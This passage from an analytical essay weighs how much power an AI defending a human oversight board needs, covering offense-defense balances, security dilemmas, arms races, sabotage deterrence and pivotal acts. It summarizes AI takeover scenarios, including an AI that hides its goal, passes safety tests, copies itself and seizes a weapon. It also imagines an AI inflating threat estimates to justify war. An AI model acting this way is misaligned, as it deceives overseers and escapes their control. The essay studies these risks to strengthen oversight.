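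Voters need the same protection as the board. An AI that can out-argue champion debaters could answer a rival's propaganda, but it could also persuade voters to keep the board's government in office. Voters would then lose their ability to replace the people who control the AI. The board would do better to publish its evidence and let journalists, opposition parties and other people's AI systems argue about it. Some propaganda that the board's AI might have defeated will succeed, and the board should accept that loss.

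## Whether one weak domain decides the whole

The board depends on its software, its members' health, its wealth and its beliefs. Each has its own offense-defense balance, and a rival can choose which one to attack. If it chooses well, the board's other defenses may count for nothing. The argument goes like this:

1. An attacker chooses the domain in which to attack.
2. In some domains, one success is enough to disable the overseers.
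3. At least one of those domains favors attack.
4. Therefore, strong defenses in the other domains don't keep the overseers safe.

otto.barten and Martin call a short version of this the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, and a win there is sufficient for a takeover, then the whole defense fails. As logic this is hard to dispute, because the word "sufficient" already contains the conclusion. The hard part is showing that such a domain exists. Their article rates these domains:

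| Domain | Who has the advantage now | Some of the main uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | strongly favors attack | whether detection can keep up with new pathogens |
| Cyber | moderately favors attack | how far formal verification can scale |
| Mass persuasion | unclear, perhaps favors attack | whether truth prevails |
| Persuasion of individuals | unclear, depends on context | whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
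| Physical defense | depends on context | how fast defenders respond, and what new weapons appear |
| Control of economic niches | uncertain | how large an economic base a takeover needs |

These ratings are speculative. Barten confirmed in the comments that he and Martin used AI for the research and parts of the text, though he said about half of it involved no AI. Only biology and cyber have definite ratings, and only biology's is strong. But as Esvelt argued, pandemics are of little use to a state that wants to take control of something. The table therefore only modestly supports the claim that a decisive domain favors attack.

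### Tyre's conditions

Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* makes the argument easier to test by asking when people would have to prevent a hostile AI from existing because they couldn't defend against it later. Tyre thinks they would have to if a method of attack that can be prepared with few resources or in secret decides conflict between powerful AIs. The method must also either make attack easier than defense or make intelligence count for more than material resources.

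To explain how intelligence can outweigh resources, Tyre imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones. One has an intelligence of 100 on some scale and the other has 150. He doesn't say how many extra drones the less intelligent AI needs to make up the difference, but suppose a fleet's strength is the number of drones multiplied by the AI's intelligence raised to a power *n*. The less intelligent AI then needs 1.5 times as many drones if *n* is 1, and about 58 times as many if *n* is 10.

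This matters less to the board than the example suggests, because its rivals run AIs of comparable ability. Even with *n* at 10, an AI that was 5% more intelligent than its opponent could make up for the opponent having 1.6 times as many drones, but not many more. Tyre accepts that if his conditions failed, a large number of reasonably well-aligned AIs could defeat attacks by the most powerful AI in the world. That AI's lead would have to be small, and the defending AIs would have to refuse to collude with it.

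An AI with a large lead in intelligence may need only one domain where intelligence wins, because it can turn its gains there into material resources. Tyre imagines that defenders have patched most software flaws, learned to detect manipulation and found that the most exotic weapons are impossible. A hostile AI could still trade stocks or sell better products for months or years, then build far more armed drones than the humans have. Kokotajlo (2025) argues similarly in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, where one hostile AI controls American and Chinese industry. France might make its power grid impossible to hack, but it would still have to beat that AI's army of robots.

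The requirement that an attack be cheap or hard to detect explains why the world has survived nuclear weapons, which are extremely hard to defend against except by threatening to retaliate. Building them requires scarce uranium and a long, difficult program, and Tyre thinks this is why other countries have been able to limit them to about nine states. A domain can therefore heavily favor attack and still be tolerable if few actors can enter it and others can watch them. Screening DNA orders is an attempt to bring biology closer to these conditions.

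Tyre nevertheless expects all his conditions to hold, because of what he calls adverse selection. The attacker picks whichever of all possible methods suits it best, so the overall offense-defense balance matches the balance in the defender's weakest domain. For defense to win overall, it would have to be easier than attack in every domain an attacker might choose, which Tyre considers a strong and strange claim.

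Even if defenders achieved this, it might not last. In Tyre's example, infantry formations dominated war until the stirrup made mounted knights more effective, and knights dominated until longbows and firearms arrived. He expects each new generation of scientific AI to "re-roll the dice", perhaps every few months. If each generation had a 10% chance of opening a cheap and decisive method of attack, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the next 20 did so.

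But that figure assumes the chance never falls. If it began at 10% and halved with each generation, the chance that such a method ever appeared would be only about 19%. New technology also gives defenders new tools, and Tyre notes that attackers have often had an advantage only until somebody found a countermeasure. He speculates that very intelligent AIs might foresee the countermeasures and never build some weapons, just as a chess player avoids a capture that would lose the queen a move later.

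But a temporary advantage can be enough, as O'Keefe argued. A commenter on Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* suggested that tanks and aircraft made attack easier for a while at the start of the Second World War. The commenter accepted that such shifts tend to reverse, but didn't want pandemic deaths to rise ten-thousandfold first.

### How freely an attacker can choose

One of Tyre's readers objected that, by this reasoning, Russia should easily have defeated Ukraine because it could choose among many ways to attack, yet it failed to win quickly. Tyre was unsure what to make of this but offered two possible explanations. Russia may have wanted to take Ukraine rather than annihilate it, since he thinks its nuclear weapons would be enough to destroy the country. We may also mostly remember evenly matched conflicts, because very uneven ones end quickly or never start.

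The point about Russia's goals is sound and narrows the argument, because adverse selection works best for an attacker who will accept any outcome in which the defender is gone. History may understate how often attack is easy, as the point about memory shows, but that isn't evidence that a decisive method of attack exists now.

New technology may also have reduced the advantage of choosing where to attack. Small Wars Journal's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (2026) summarizes "Easier to Start, Harder to Win", an essay by Shashank Joshi, The Economist's outgoing defense editor. One theme of the essay is that drones, satellites and better networks have made the battlefield far more transparent. An attacker gains less from picking a weak point if the defender can see the attack coming and send help.

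The board's rivals also have different options. A criminal group may be able to rent a powerful hacking model but can't outgrow the world economy. A hostile state could pay for almost anything, but releasing a contagious pathogen would endanger its own population. The board's AI should therefore assess which domain is weakest against each rival, and how sure that rival can be that it has found the weak point.

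The law limits the defender more than the attacker. otto.barten and Martin compare a defensive AI to a security company, a police force, an army, a secret service or a government. An AI that works like a police force can act only after somebody breaks the law, and only on its own territory. A rival could therefore prepare abroad, or do nothing illegal until its final move. But a lawful AI may have money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of other authorities, which a rival in hiding would struggle to get.

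An attacker's choice also depends on what the defender does. If the board's AI makes the software nearly impossible to break into, a rival may start bribing engineers. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* describes a country that builds walls nobody can cross. Its neighbor has a contagious biological weapon but has never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so the stronger defense creates a new danger. The board should therefore ask how its rivals would respond before it pays for any defense.

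### What one victory achieves

German submarines came close to cutting off Allied shipping in the Atlantic during the First World War, but Germany still lost. A reader of Tyre used this case to argue that dominance in one area of war seldom decides the outcome. Tyre attributes the submarines' defeat to the convoy system, in which merchant ships sail together under escort. The submarines did their damage over months, which gave the Allies time to adopt convoys. A weak domain is much more likely to be decisive if the damage there comes faster than defenders can respond.

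The damage from a successful attack also depends on whether the defender can recover. Poisoning all seven board members would be terrible, but the board would survive if the law named seven successors in other cities. Naming them takes almost no effort. If a rival emptied the government's accounts, a court might be able to recover the money. But nobody can undo the theft of the AI's software, because the thief can make more copies.

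Recovery can save lives even after the worst attacks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains rather than from blasts and radiation. He therefore wants homes and villages to be able to produce their own power and food.

Most human rivals want something from the board besides its destruction. A hostile state that hopes to use the board's AI has to capture it intact, and a company needs customers and working courts. These goals add steps to an attack, and the defender can interrupt any step. otto.barten and Martin illustrate their theorem with an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades somebody to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire again unless humanity obeys. This plan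 is short, but it involves hacking, persuasion and physical security, so a strong defense in any one of them might stop it. The extremely deadly pathogen they also suggest is a better example of a win in a single domain.

This reassurance is weaker if the attacker doesn't need a habitable world. An AI that wants people gone doesn't need their obedience, their farmland or, as O'Keefe noted, a breathable atmosphere. Tyre adds that wars of annihilation might be more common between AIs if they fight to prevent future competition rather than to seize what the other side has now. For now, however, an AI needs power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. It would gain most of these extra ways to attack only once robots could do that work.

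Such an attacker could also combine its methods. In the comments under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Viliam imagines an AI that releases a virus designed to get past air filters, poisons the drinking water, turns household appliances into weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Another commenter, abramdemski, says that a hostile superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can think of. That may well be true of an AI vastly more intelligent than its opponents. But this argument depends on the gap in intelligence and would apply no matter how strong the known domains were, so it can't help the board decide whether to buy air filters or hire more guards.

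### Whether the defender needs every capability of the attacker

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that to protect people indefinitely from hostile AIs, an AI needs broadly all the capabilities those AIs have. It may need them at a higher or lower level, and may need others as well. If this is right, the board's AI would have to be able to do as much damage as a rival could with the same resources, and every domain would add to how dangerous that AI could become.

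The post says that it doesn't argue for the thesis in depth, but it gives some plausible reasons. Two sides with very different aims can meet in situations where they need the same skills. For example, hackers and security engineers need the same understanding of how computers work and both have to look for flaws. Police officers in a gunfight with terrorists need to be able to shoot, just as the terrorists do.

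The post also describes how the thesis could fail. A defender can sometimes block a whole class of attacks with a general measure, without finding each flaw. One example in the comments on *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* is the proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel, and writing such a proof is very different from breaking into a system.

Air filters are an even simpler counterexample to the idea that defenders need the attacker's skills, because a company can make them without knowing how to design a virus. Buterin estimated in the 80,000 Hours interview that better air could reduce the number of people each case infects from 18 to nine or fewer. But filters alone wouldn't make the weak domain safe. If each case infects nine others, an outbreak still grows very quickly, and other measures would have to cut transmission by a further 89% to stop it.

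Buterin also pointed out that Ukraine, which had almost no navy, cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. This shows that a defender doesn't need the same equipment as its attacker. It is weaker evidence against the symmetry thesis, because Ukraine still needed the ability to sink ships.

The thesis is most convincing where defenders have to find particular flaws before attackers do, and least convincing where a general barrier works. It also concerns an AI's abilities rather than the tools and materials it has. The board's AI may need to know which poisons a food inspection would miss, but it doesn't need a supply of them. The board should prefer general barriers where they exist. Elsewhere, it may have to accept an AI with dangerous knowledge and limit the tools it can use.

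The symmetry thesis is almost the reverse of the strategy-stealing assumption, which suggests that equal capabilities would be enough if the board's coalition held most of the world's resources. Under the symmetry thesis, anything less than equal capabilities would be too little. According to the post, neither is entirely right, and a board with good general barriers might need much less capability than its rivals have.

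### Worst domain, sum or layers

The Course Correct leaves open how to combine several offense-defense balances into one. Its example concerns conflicts between different pairs of countries, and it mentions averaging the balances, weighting them by how much harm each conflict could do, and checking whether any one of them crosses a dangerous threshold. Averaging would be a bad way to combine balances across domains. Suppose an attacker has to spend 100 times as much as the defender in one domain but only a fiftieth as much in another. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 1.4, which seems to favor defense slightly, yet a rival could win in the second domain by spending far less than the defender.

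The earlier ratio formula gives a more useful answer. Suppose a rival with 10 units of power can attack in any one of three domains, the board accepts a 5% chance that the attack succeeds, and no defense works in more than one domain. As before, a larger *k* means defense is easier. The values are invented.

| What the rival attacks | *k* | Power the AI needs there |
|---|---|---|
| The board's software | 10 | 19 |
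| The board's decisions, by persuasion | 5 | 38 |
| The members' health | 2 | 95 |

The AI needs 152 units in total, because the rival would attack any domain the AI left open. The weakest domain accounts for 63% of that total, so it largely but not entirely determines the requirement. If the AI had only 100 units, it would do best to divide them so that an attack had the same 7.4% chance of success in every domain. An equal split would leave a 13% chance in the weakest domain.

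The worst domain decides the whole only when the AI lacks the resources to defend it well enough. If *k* for the members' health were 0.01, the AI would need 19,000 units to protect them, and needing fewer units in the other two domains would make no difference. The board should then change what the attacker can gain, for example by naming successors or scattering its members, instead of trying to use more resources than the attacker.

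The risks add up when rivals attack in several domains at once. If three rivals with 10 units each attack in different domains, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14%. To bring the total down to 5% with equal risk in each domain, the AI would need about 464 units, three times as many as before.

Multiplying the risks is right only when an attack has to get through several defenses in a row. otto.barten and Martin compare such defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. In their invented example, an AI that manages logistics hides its real goal, passes its safety tests, and then starts copying itself and breaking into warehouse controls. Network security detects strange encrypted traffic, a separate monitor detects unusual use of computing power, and staff disconnect the AI before it can do serious harm.

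A strong domain makes up for a weak one only if the attack has to pass through both. Different domains don't usually protect each other in this way. For example, a company that screens DNA orders can't stop somebody from deceiving a board member.

Buterin's essay, which Kokotajlo reposted with his own comments, applies layered defense to disease. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, rapid testing threefold and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, so a disease that would otherwise spread from each case to 15 others would spread to 0.83 and die out. But he puts the overall cut at "perhaps 10-20x", and after a tenfold cut each case would still infect 1.5 others, so the disease would keep spreading. He adds that even a partly effective defense could deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

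He also lists the conditions for these defenses to work against a hostile AI. The AI must not control all the local authorities that provide physical security, be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, or have so much influence over public opinion that nobody bothers with defense. So a failure in cyber conflict or persuasion could disable the defenses against disease. This is a better reason to fear a single failure than the claim that biology favors attack. The board should look for the domain that its other defenses depend on, which may not be the one that looks weakest.

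A numerical example shows how much this dependence matters. Suppose an attack must get past several layers, each failing 20% of the time. The middle column also includes a 2% chance that one event, such as the theft of an administrator's password, disables every layer at once.

| Number of layers | Attack succeeds if layers fail independently | With a 2% chance of a shared failure | If all layers always fail together |
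|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 20% |

When four layers share a weakness, adding a fifth barely helps. Halving the chance of the shared failure would reduce the attack's chance of success from 2.2% to about 1.2%.

The most obvious shared weakness is the board's own AI. If it runs the network monitoring, air filters and visitor screening, one defect could disable all three. A second company's AI might have the same defect, since AI companies tend to train their models with similar methods and data, as abramdemski warns. The board should keep some defenses that don't depend on any AI, such as filters with a manual switch, human guards and backups in a locked room.

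## When gathering power makes the overseers less safe

In most of the examples so far, the rival has a fixed amount of power, but real rivals respond. If the board's AI buys 50,000 chips to search for flaws in the board's software, a hostile state sees that the same chips could find flaws in its own software. It may buy more chips too, or attack before the board's are running.

Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of attacking in a given year and the attack has a 10% chance of success, so the board's yearly risk is 2%. The AI then doubles its power, which cuts the attack's chance of success to about 5.3% under the earlier ratio formula. If this frightens the rival so much that its chance of attacking rises to 50%, the board's yearly risk increases to 2.6%, even though its AI is twice as powerful.

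### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of this problem. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. But the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open was also large enough to raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so it threatened them whatever Britain intended. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the result as a spiral, in which states that want only security still end up competing and sometimes fighting.

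Protection also tends to spread. Once Britain held India, it had to guard the sea routes there, so it cared who controlled South Africa and Egypt. The British politician Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new region that Britain supposedly had to guard for India's sake. The board's AI could expand its protection in the same way, from a data center to the power station that supplies it, then to the company that supplies the power station, and each step would give it a reason to interfere with somebody else.

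Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense is easier, and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can't tell them apart** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first may be the best protection. | States still alarm one another, but all of them can be fairly safe at once. |
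| **Others can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone, and they get some warning of aggression, but aggression may succeed. | The safest case. |

He thought most periods of history were closest to the top right. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, largely because its leaders wrongly believed that attack was easy.

Which case the AI's purchases fall into depends on the kind of conflict it would use them in. Data centers fall into the most dangerous case if the conflict is cyber and attack is easier than defense, because the same chips can repair software or break into it. A rival can count the buildings in satellite images but can't see what the chips are doing. Letting inspectors in would help, but the owner could change the software after they left.

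Drones can be in any of the four cases. Long-range armed drones are as ambiguous as data centers. Interceptors that can't fly beyond the edge of the capital are obviously defensive, and if enough of them could fill the air around a target, they would also make defense easier. Jervis noted that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, so the board should display its interceptors openly.

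Monitoring is harmless when the AI watches the board's own networks, but tracking a rival's hidden forces can threaten the rival. In Jervis's example, a country may want to find submarines to protect its merchant ships in a long war, but the same skill could let it destroy the submarines carrying the nuclear missiles that the other side needs to deter an attack.

**Vaccine plants** usually belong in the bottom left, because germs are hard to stop but vaccines don't hurt anyone. The exception is when two sides are at peace only because neither could survive a war. Protecting one's own population then threatens the other side, which is why many arms controllers opposed missile defenses for cities. A country that secretly vaccinated its own people against a rare pathogen might appear to be preparing to release it. Offering the vaccine to everyone would remove most of that suspicion.

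### When an arms race settles

The earlier formula can include a rival that responds. Suppose the rival starts with *A*<sub>0</sub> units of attacking power and adds *r* units for every unit that the AI buys. With *L* as the risk limit and *k* as how much a unit of defense counts against a unit of attack, the AI needs

*q* = (1 − *L*) / (*kL*)

units of defense for each unit of attack. The required power is then

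*D*<sub>req</sub> = *qA*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *rq*)

provided that *rq* is less than 1. If it isn't, no amount is enough.

In the earlier case, with a 10-unit rival, a 5% limit and *k* = 10, *q* is 1.9, so the AI acquires 19 units. If the rival responds to each increase by adding a quarter as much, it first adds 4.75 units, and the AI needs another 9. The rival then adds about 2.3, and the AI needs another 4.3. Each round is a little less than half the size of the last, so both sides' totals level off.

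| Share of each purchase the rival matches | Power the AI ends up needing | Power the rival ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 10 |
| 25% | 36 | 19 |
| 50% | 380 | 200 |
| 60% | no amount is enough | grows without end |

At 60%, each round is 14% larger than the one before. More power still lowers the risk, but never below about 5.7%. An AI told to reach 5% would keep acquiring power forever, and at every stage it could truthfully report that the board was slightly safer than before.

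With *k* at 10, the race settles if the rival matches less than 53% of each purchase. With *k* at 1, the rival must match less than 5.3%, while with *k* at 100 the race settles even if the rival adds five units for every one the AI adds. A very cautious board can start a race that a more tolerant one would avoid. If the board lowers its limit from 5% to 1% with *k* at 10, the race settles only if the rival matches less than about 10%.

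The rival may be just as cautious. Suppose both sides insist on a 5% limit and every unit of power can both attack and defend. Each side then needs at least *q* times what the other has, so both can be satisfied only if *q* is at most 1, which requires *k* to be at least 19. If *k* is 20 and each side has 10 units, an attack by either one has a 4.8% chance of success, and both can stop adding power. If *k* is 10, at least one side will always feel unsafe, even if neither would ever attack.

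These numbers illustrate Jervis's top row. In the bottom row, the AI can protect the board with purchases that don't threaten the rival, so a peaceful rival has little reason to match them and *r* is close to zero. If a rival keeps arming in response to purchases like air filters, the board has useful evidence about its intentions. Real rivals don't follow a fixed rule, so one might ignore ten purchases and panic at the eleventh.

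### Whether easier attack can make states better off

The usual view is that easier attack makes everyone worse off. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that this is true only up to a point. Their model has two identical states. In each period, each state divides its resources between arms and consumption, sees how much the other has armed, and decides whether to attack. An attacker with *a* units of arms defeats a defender with *d* units with probability

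*ma* / (*ma* + *d*)

which is the earlier formula with *m* equal to 1/*k*. A war eliminates the loser, whose payoff is zero from then on. The winner takes everything in dispute, gets some benefit from the loser's territory, pays for the war and never needs arms again. Welfare is the sum of both states' expected payoffs, with later periods counting for less.

When attack is very hard, a few arms are enough to keep the peace. As attack gets easier, states have to spend more on deterrence, until they can no longer deter each other and war follows. If attack becomes easier still, who attacks matters more than who has the bigger army, so states spend less on arms. Wars also end faster because fewer operations end in stalemate. Welfare is therefore lowest when attack is neither very hard nor very easy.

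The table applies their formulas to invented values. Each state has resources worth 1 per period, and each period counts 10% less than the one before. The disputed issues are worth 0.5 per period, the loser's territory is worth 0.5, and the war costs the winner 0.1.

| Ease of attack | Outcome | Average payoff per state |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly impossible | peace with almost no arms | 12.5 |
| *k* = 2.67 | peace, with 37.5% of resources spent on arms | 8.75 |
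| *k* = 1 | war, with all resources spent on arms | 8.75 (17.5 for the winner, 0 for the loser) |
| Nearly certain to succeed | war, with almost nothing spent on arms | 9.75 (18.5 for the winner, 1 for the loser) |

Very easy attack leaves both winner and loser better off than the war at *k* = 1, because both spend less on arms. But it beats the peace at *k* = 2.67 only because the winner's gains offset the loser's ruin in the average. In either war, each state has an even chance of elimination. The board has told its AI to keep that chance very low, and a prize for winning doesn't change that instruction. Even the average could favor the peace if losing the overseers does lasting harm beyond the loser's zero payoff, such as a permanent end to democratic control of AI. An extra loss worth slightly more than 2 would make very easy attack worse than the peace.

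The model also has only two states, so winning one war ends all competition. The board has several rivals, so after defeating one it would still need to arm against the others. Bressler and colleagues stress that leaders often overestimate how easy attack is, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. They also stress that a voluntary federation is better than conquest, and they admit that a large unified state can entrench a bad government.

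Their first result does carry over, because very easy defense is best for the board by any measure. Under one condition in the model, war is never worthwhile, however easy attack is. In the invented example, this condition holds when even the winner loses more than 0.7 per period from war. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have created this condition for many countries.

### When more power buys nothing

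Nobody can reliably shield a city from a large nuclear attack, so outspending a rival on defense would never make a state safe. Jervis observed that nuclear states are nevertheless about as safe as if defense were easy, because they can survive a first strike and retaliate. He estimated that deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than 1% of national output in the 1970s, most of it spent on redundant systems.

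Beyond a certain point, more weapons add little. Suppose one missile submarine carries enough warheads to deter the enemy, and each of a country's submarines has an 80% chance of surviving a surprise attack, independently of the others. With three submarines, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one survives, and a fourth raises this only to 99.8%. Finding out whether a new sensor could locate all the submarines at once would be much more useful than building a fifth.

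The board faces a similar problem wherever *k* is very low. At *k* = 0.01, even the 19,000 units required earlier aren't enough if the rival adds one unit for every 1,900 the AI buys, so the board would do better to make the attack pointless.

Retaliation is a poor way for the board to do this. The board might never learn who released a pathogen, whereas a state usually knows who fired a missile at it, and the attackers Esvelt worries about wouldn't fear punishment anyway. If the board were dead, its AI would have to retaliate with no overseers to stop it, perhaps because of a false alarm. The AI shouldn't have that authority. The board's successors could decide instead, and their existence would already deprive the attacker of much of what it hoped to gain.

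A board that can survive an attack can also wait for better evidence. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore most disturbances in Europe because it was an island with a stable government and had time to react after an enemy showed its intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong neighbors, felt it couldn't wait and claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics. A board with successors, backups and offices in several cities can wait longer before acting, as Britain did.

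### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival can stop the board from gaining power without killing it, by wrecking the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers will do this to any state that seeks dominance through AI. Rivals have reason to stop the project because they would be at the state's mercy if it succeeded, and everyone may die if it lost control of its AI. A state that expects this sabotage therefore shouldn't start. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

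The sabotage could escalate. A rival might begin by spying on developers' messages, then quietly corrupt a training run so that the finished AI performs poorly. Next it could openly attack the cooling systems or the power supply, and finally bomb the data center or threaten something else the state values. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the owner could prevent all this. Data centers above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, while building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still sabotage a buried data center.

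They want states to keep this deterrent stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. They also want states to accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI inspectors might one day check a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, without revealing secrets.

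The main criticism is that a bid for AI dominance is much harder to recognize than a missile launch. Suppose one large data center in 20 is part of such a bid, and a rival's intelligence service identifies 90% of these but also wrongly suspects 10% of the others. Only about a third of the data centers it suspects are real threats. If the rival sabotages every suspected site, it will mostly hit innocent targets, but if it waits to be sure, the dangerous project may already have succeeded. Inspections would reduce this error, but states have to agree to them first.

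Secrecy makes the problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a state that can't tell sabotage from bad luck may not be deterred, or may retaliate for an attack that never happened. Their proposal seems to make a stronger case that rivals will be tempted to attack than that this temptation will keep the peace.

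The board's rivals will act on what they believe its AI could become. The AI's loyalty to the board won't reassure them, because they don't oversee it. Above some size, a data center may attract more attacks than it prevents. Strong passwords and guards would protect it from thieves without alarming other states, but putting it in a secret bunker to survive a strike might provoke one.

### Striking first and pivotal acts

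The danger may grow with the number of people who control powerful AI. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) imagines that developers learn to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities or better, that reliably obeys its owners. If AGI then spreads, some owner will eventually order one to hide, build automated factories, make itself more intelligent and take over. Herd thinks the first to do this would probably win, because causing an explosion by surprise is easier than preventing one.

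Herd compares the situation to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do. The chance of disaster rises quickly with the number of players. If each owner had a 1% chance per year of giving the order, the yearly risk would be about 9% with nine owners and 63% with a hundred. He notes that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with only nine nuclear states.

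The board would rather live in peace than win, so its position is closer to what Jervis calls a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and all eat well, but any of them may run after a rabbit for fear that somebody else will do so first. The board has to overcome a similar fear. Inspections and the ability to survive a first strike can reduce that fear, but they do much less to restrain an owner who wants to rule.

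Herd's argument raises the question of a pivotal act, one large action that prevents anyone else from building or using a dangerous AI. He expected such an act to be difficult if AI improves gradually. A commenter objected that this was inconsistent with the first attacker being able to win, because a well-meaning group could use the same abilities to stop every other project. If the attacker couldn't stop the other projects, the commenter argued, a new AI could displace it, and it wouldn't really have won.

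Herd accepted that the abilities would be the same but replied that the act could still be bloody and dangerous, so decent people would put it off and the worst person with an AGI might strike first. This answers the objection, but it replaces a claim about technology with one about character. The historical evidence for that claim is mixed. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Well-meaning people can evidently come to favor striking first, but neither attack happened.

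After the discussion, Herd concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spread, even at some risk. He hoped they would instead declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits to win other governments' support. He thought a handful of governments with such AIs might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless they found new ways to cooperate.

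The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that merely planning to shut down everyone else's projects by force does harm. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions won't trust it, and as it grows, its staff will stop trusting one another. Once it has a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to act before its competitors can defend themselves. Competitors will hear of the plan from former employees and race harder, partly out of fear for their own safety.

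Critch agreed that an unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build one if the world lets every project continue. But he denied that the first company to build a safe AGI must therefore destroy the others' hardware. He thought the company could instead demonstrate what its technology can do, perhaps well before it reaches AGI, and persuade neutral outsiders to regulate everyone. He wanted humanity to have tools that can disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he didn't want AI developers planning to build them.

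One commenter replied that people who favor pivotal acts have considered regulation and given up on it, and that telling them the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if the United Nations won't do it. The real disagreement seems to be about whether regulation can be relied on. Another commenter argued that deterrence and cooperation can work even when attack is easy, but conceded that a careful project may fall behind reckless ones.

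The board is a public institution, so it is better placed than a company to ask for regulation, but Critch's warning about rivals' fear still applies. If the board needs emergency shutdown tools, a separate agency should hold them, so that neither the board's AI nor anyone who captures it can use them alone.

### Choosing between more power, pre-emption and restraint

When attacking is easy, the board has good reason to buy more protection against a criminal group, which probably won't feel threatened by the board's new servers or try to match them. The case for buying more is weaker against a hostile state that matches most of what the board buys. Against such a state, the AI should first look for protection that the state can recognize as harmless, and for ways to survive an attack that the AI can't stop.

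A pre-emptive strike could make sense only if a rival's attack were very likely and the strike would probably work. Suppose a rival's attack would succeed half the time, and a first strike by the board has an 80% chance of disarming the rival. If the strike fails, the rival hits back and also succeeds half the time, so striking carries a 10% risk of losing the board. Striking is therefore safer than waiting only if the chance that the rival will attack is above 20%.

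The decision therefore depends on an estimate of what the rival intends, which the AI probably knows less well than the size of the rival's forces. An AI that wanted more power for itself could justify a war by raising its estimate from 15% to 25%, and the board would have trouble showing that the new estimate was wrong. The example also leaves out the people the strike would kill and the other rivals, who would conclude that they might be next. Even Bismarck, who fought several wars, compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death. The AI should never have the authority to start a preventive war, and its elected government should demand evidence that the rival is preparing to attack, rather than a forecast.

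Restraint is the better policy if the rival mainly fears the board and the board could survive being wrong about that. But if one undetected attack would destroy the board, waiting to see what the rival does is too dangerous. Whenever the AI asks for more power, it should tell the board how it expects each rival to respond, and the board should check those predictions against what the rivals did after the AI last gained power.

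## Whether defensive technology can shrink the requirement

How much power the board's AI needs depends on the offense-defense balance, and people can try to change that balance. In China's Warring States era, the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that this may have been one of the earliest attempts to steer technology for society's benefit. If somebody could make hacking or biological attack impractical, the board's AI could do its job with much less power.

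### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that governments could fully enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential. If the technology were a weapon that copies itself, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But governments and funders can influence how quickly different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies.

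The order in which offensive and defensive technologies arrive can matter even if both eventually do. Suppose a new weapon gives rivals a 20% chance per year of destroying the board, and the defense against it arrives three years later. The rivals then have a 49% chance of destroying the board before the defense is ready. If the defense arrives first, the weapon might do no harm.

Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, protective gear and sensors, as well as surveillance and superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people). He thought each could help against many dangers, though he acknowledged that superintelligence was itself dangerous. The board has reason to be more selective, because it would like to do without an AI that has superhuman abilities and can see everyone's activities.

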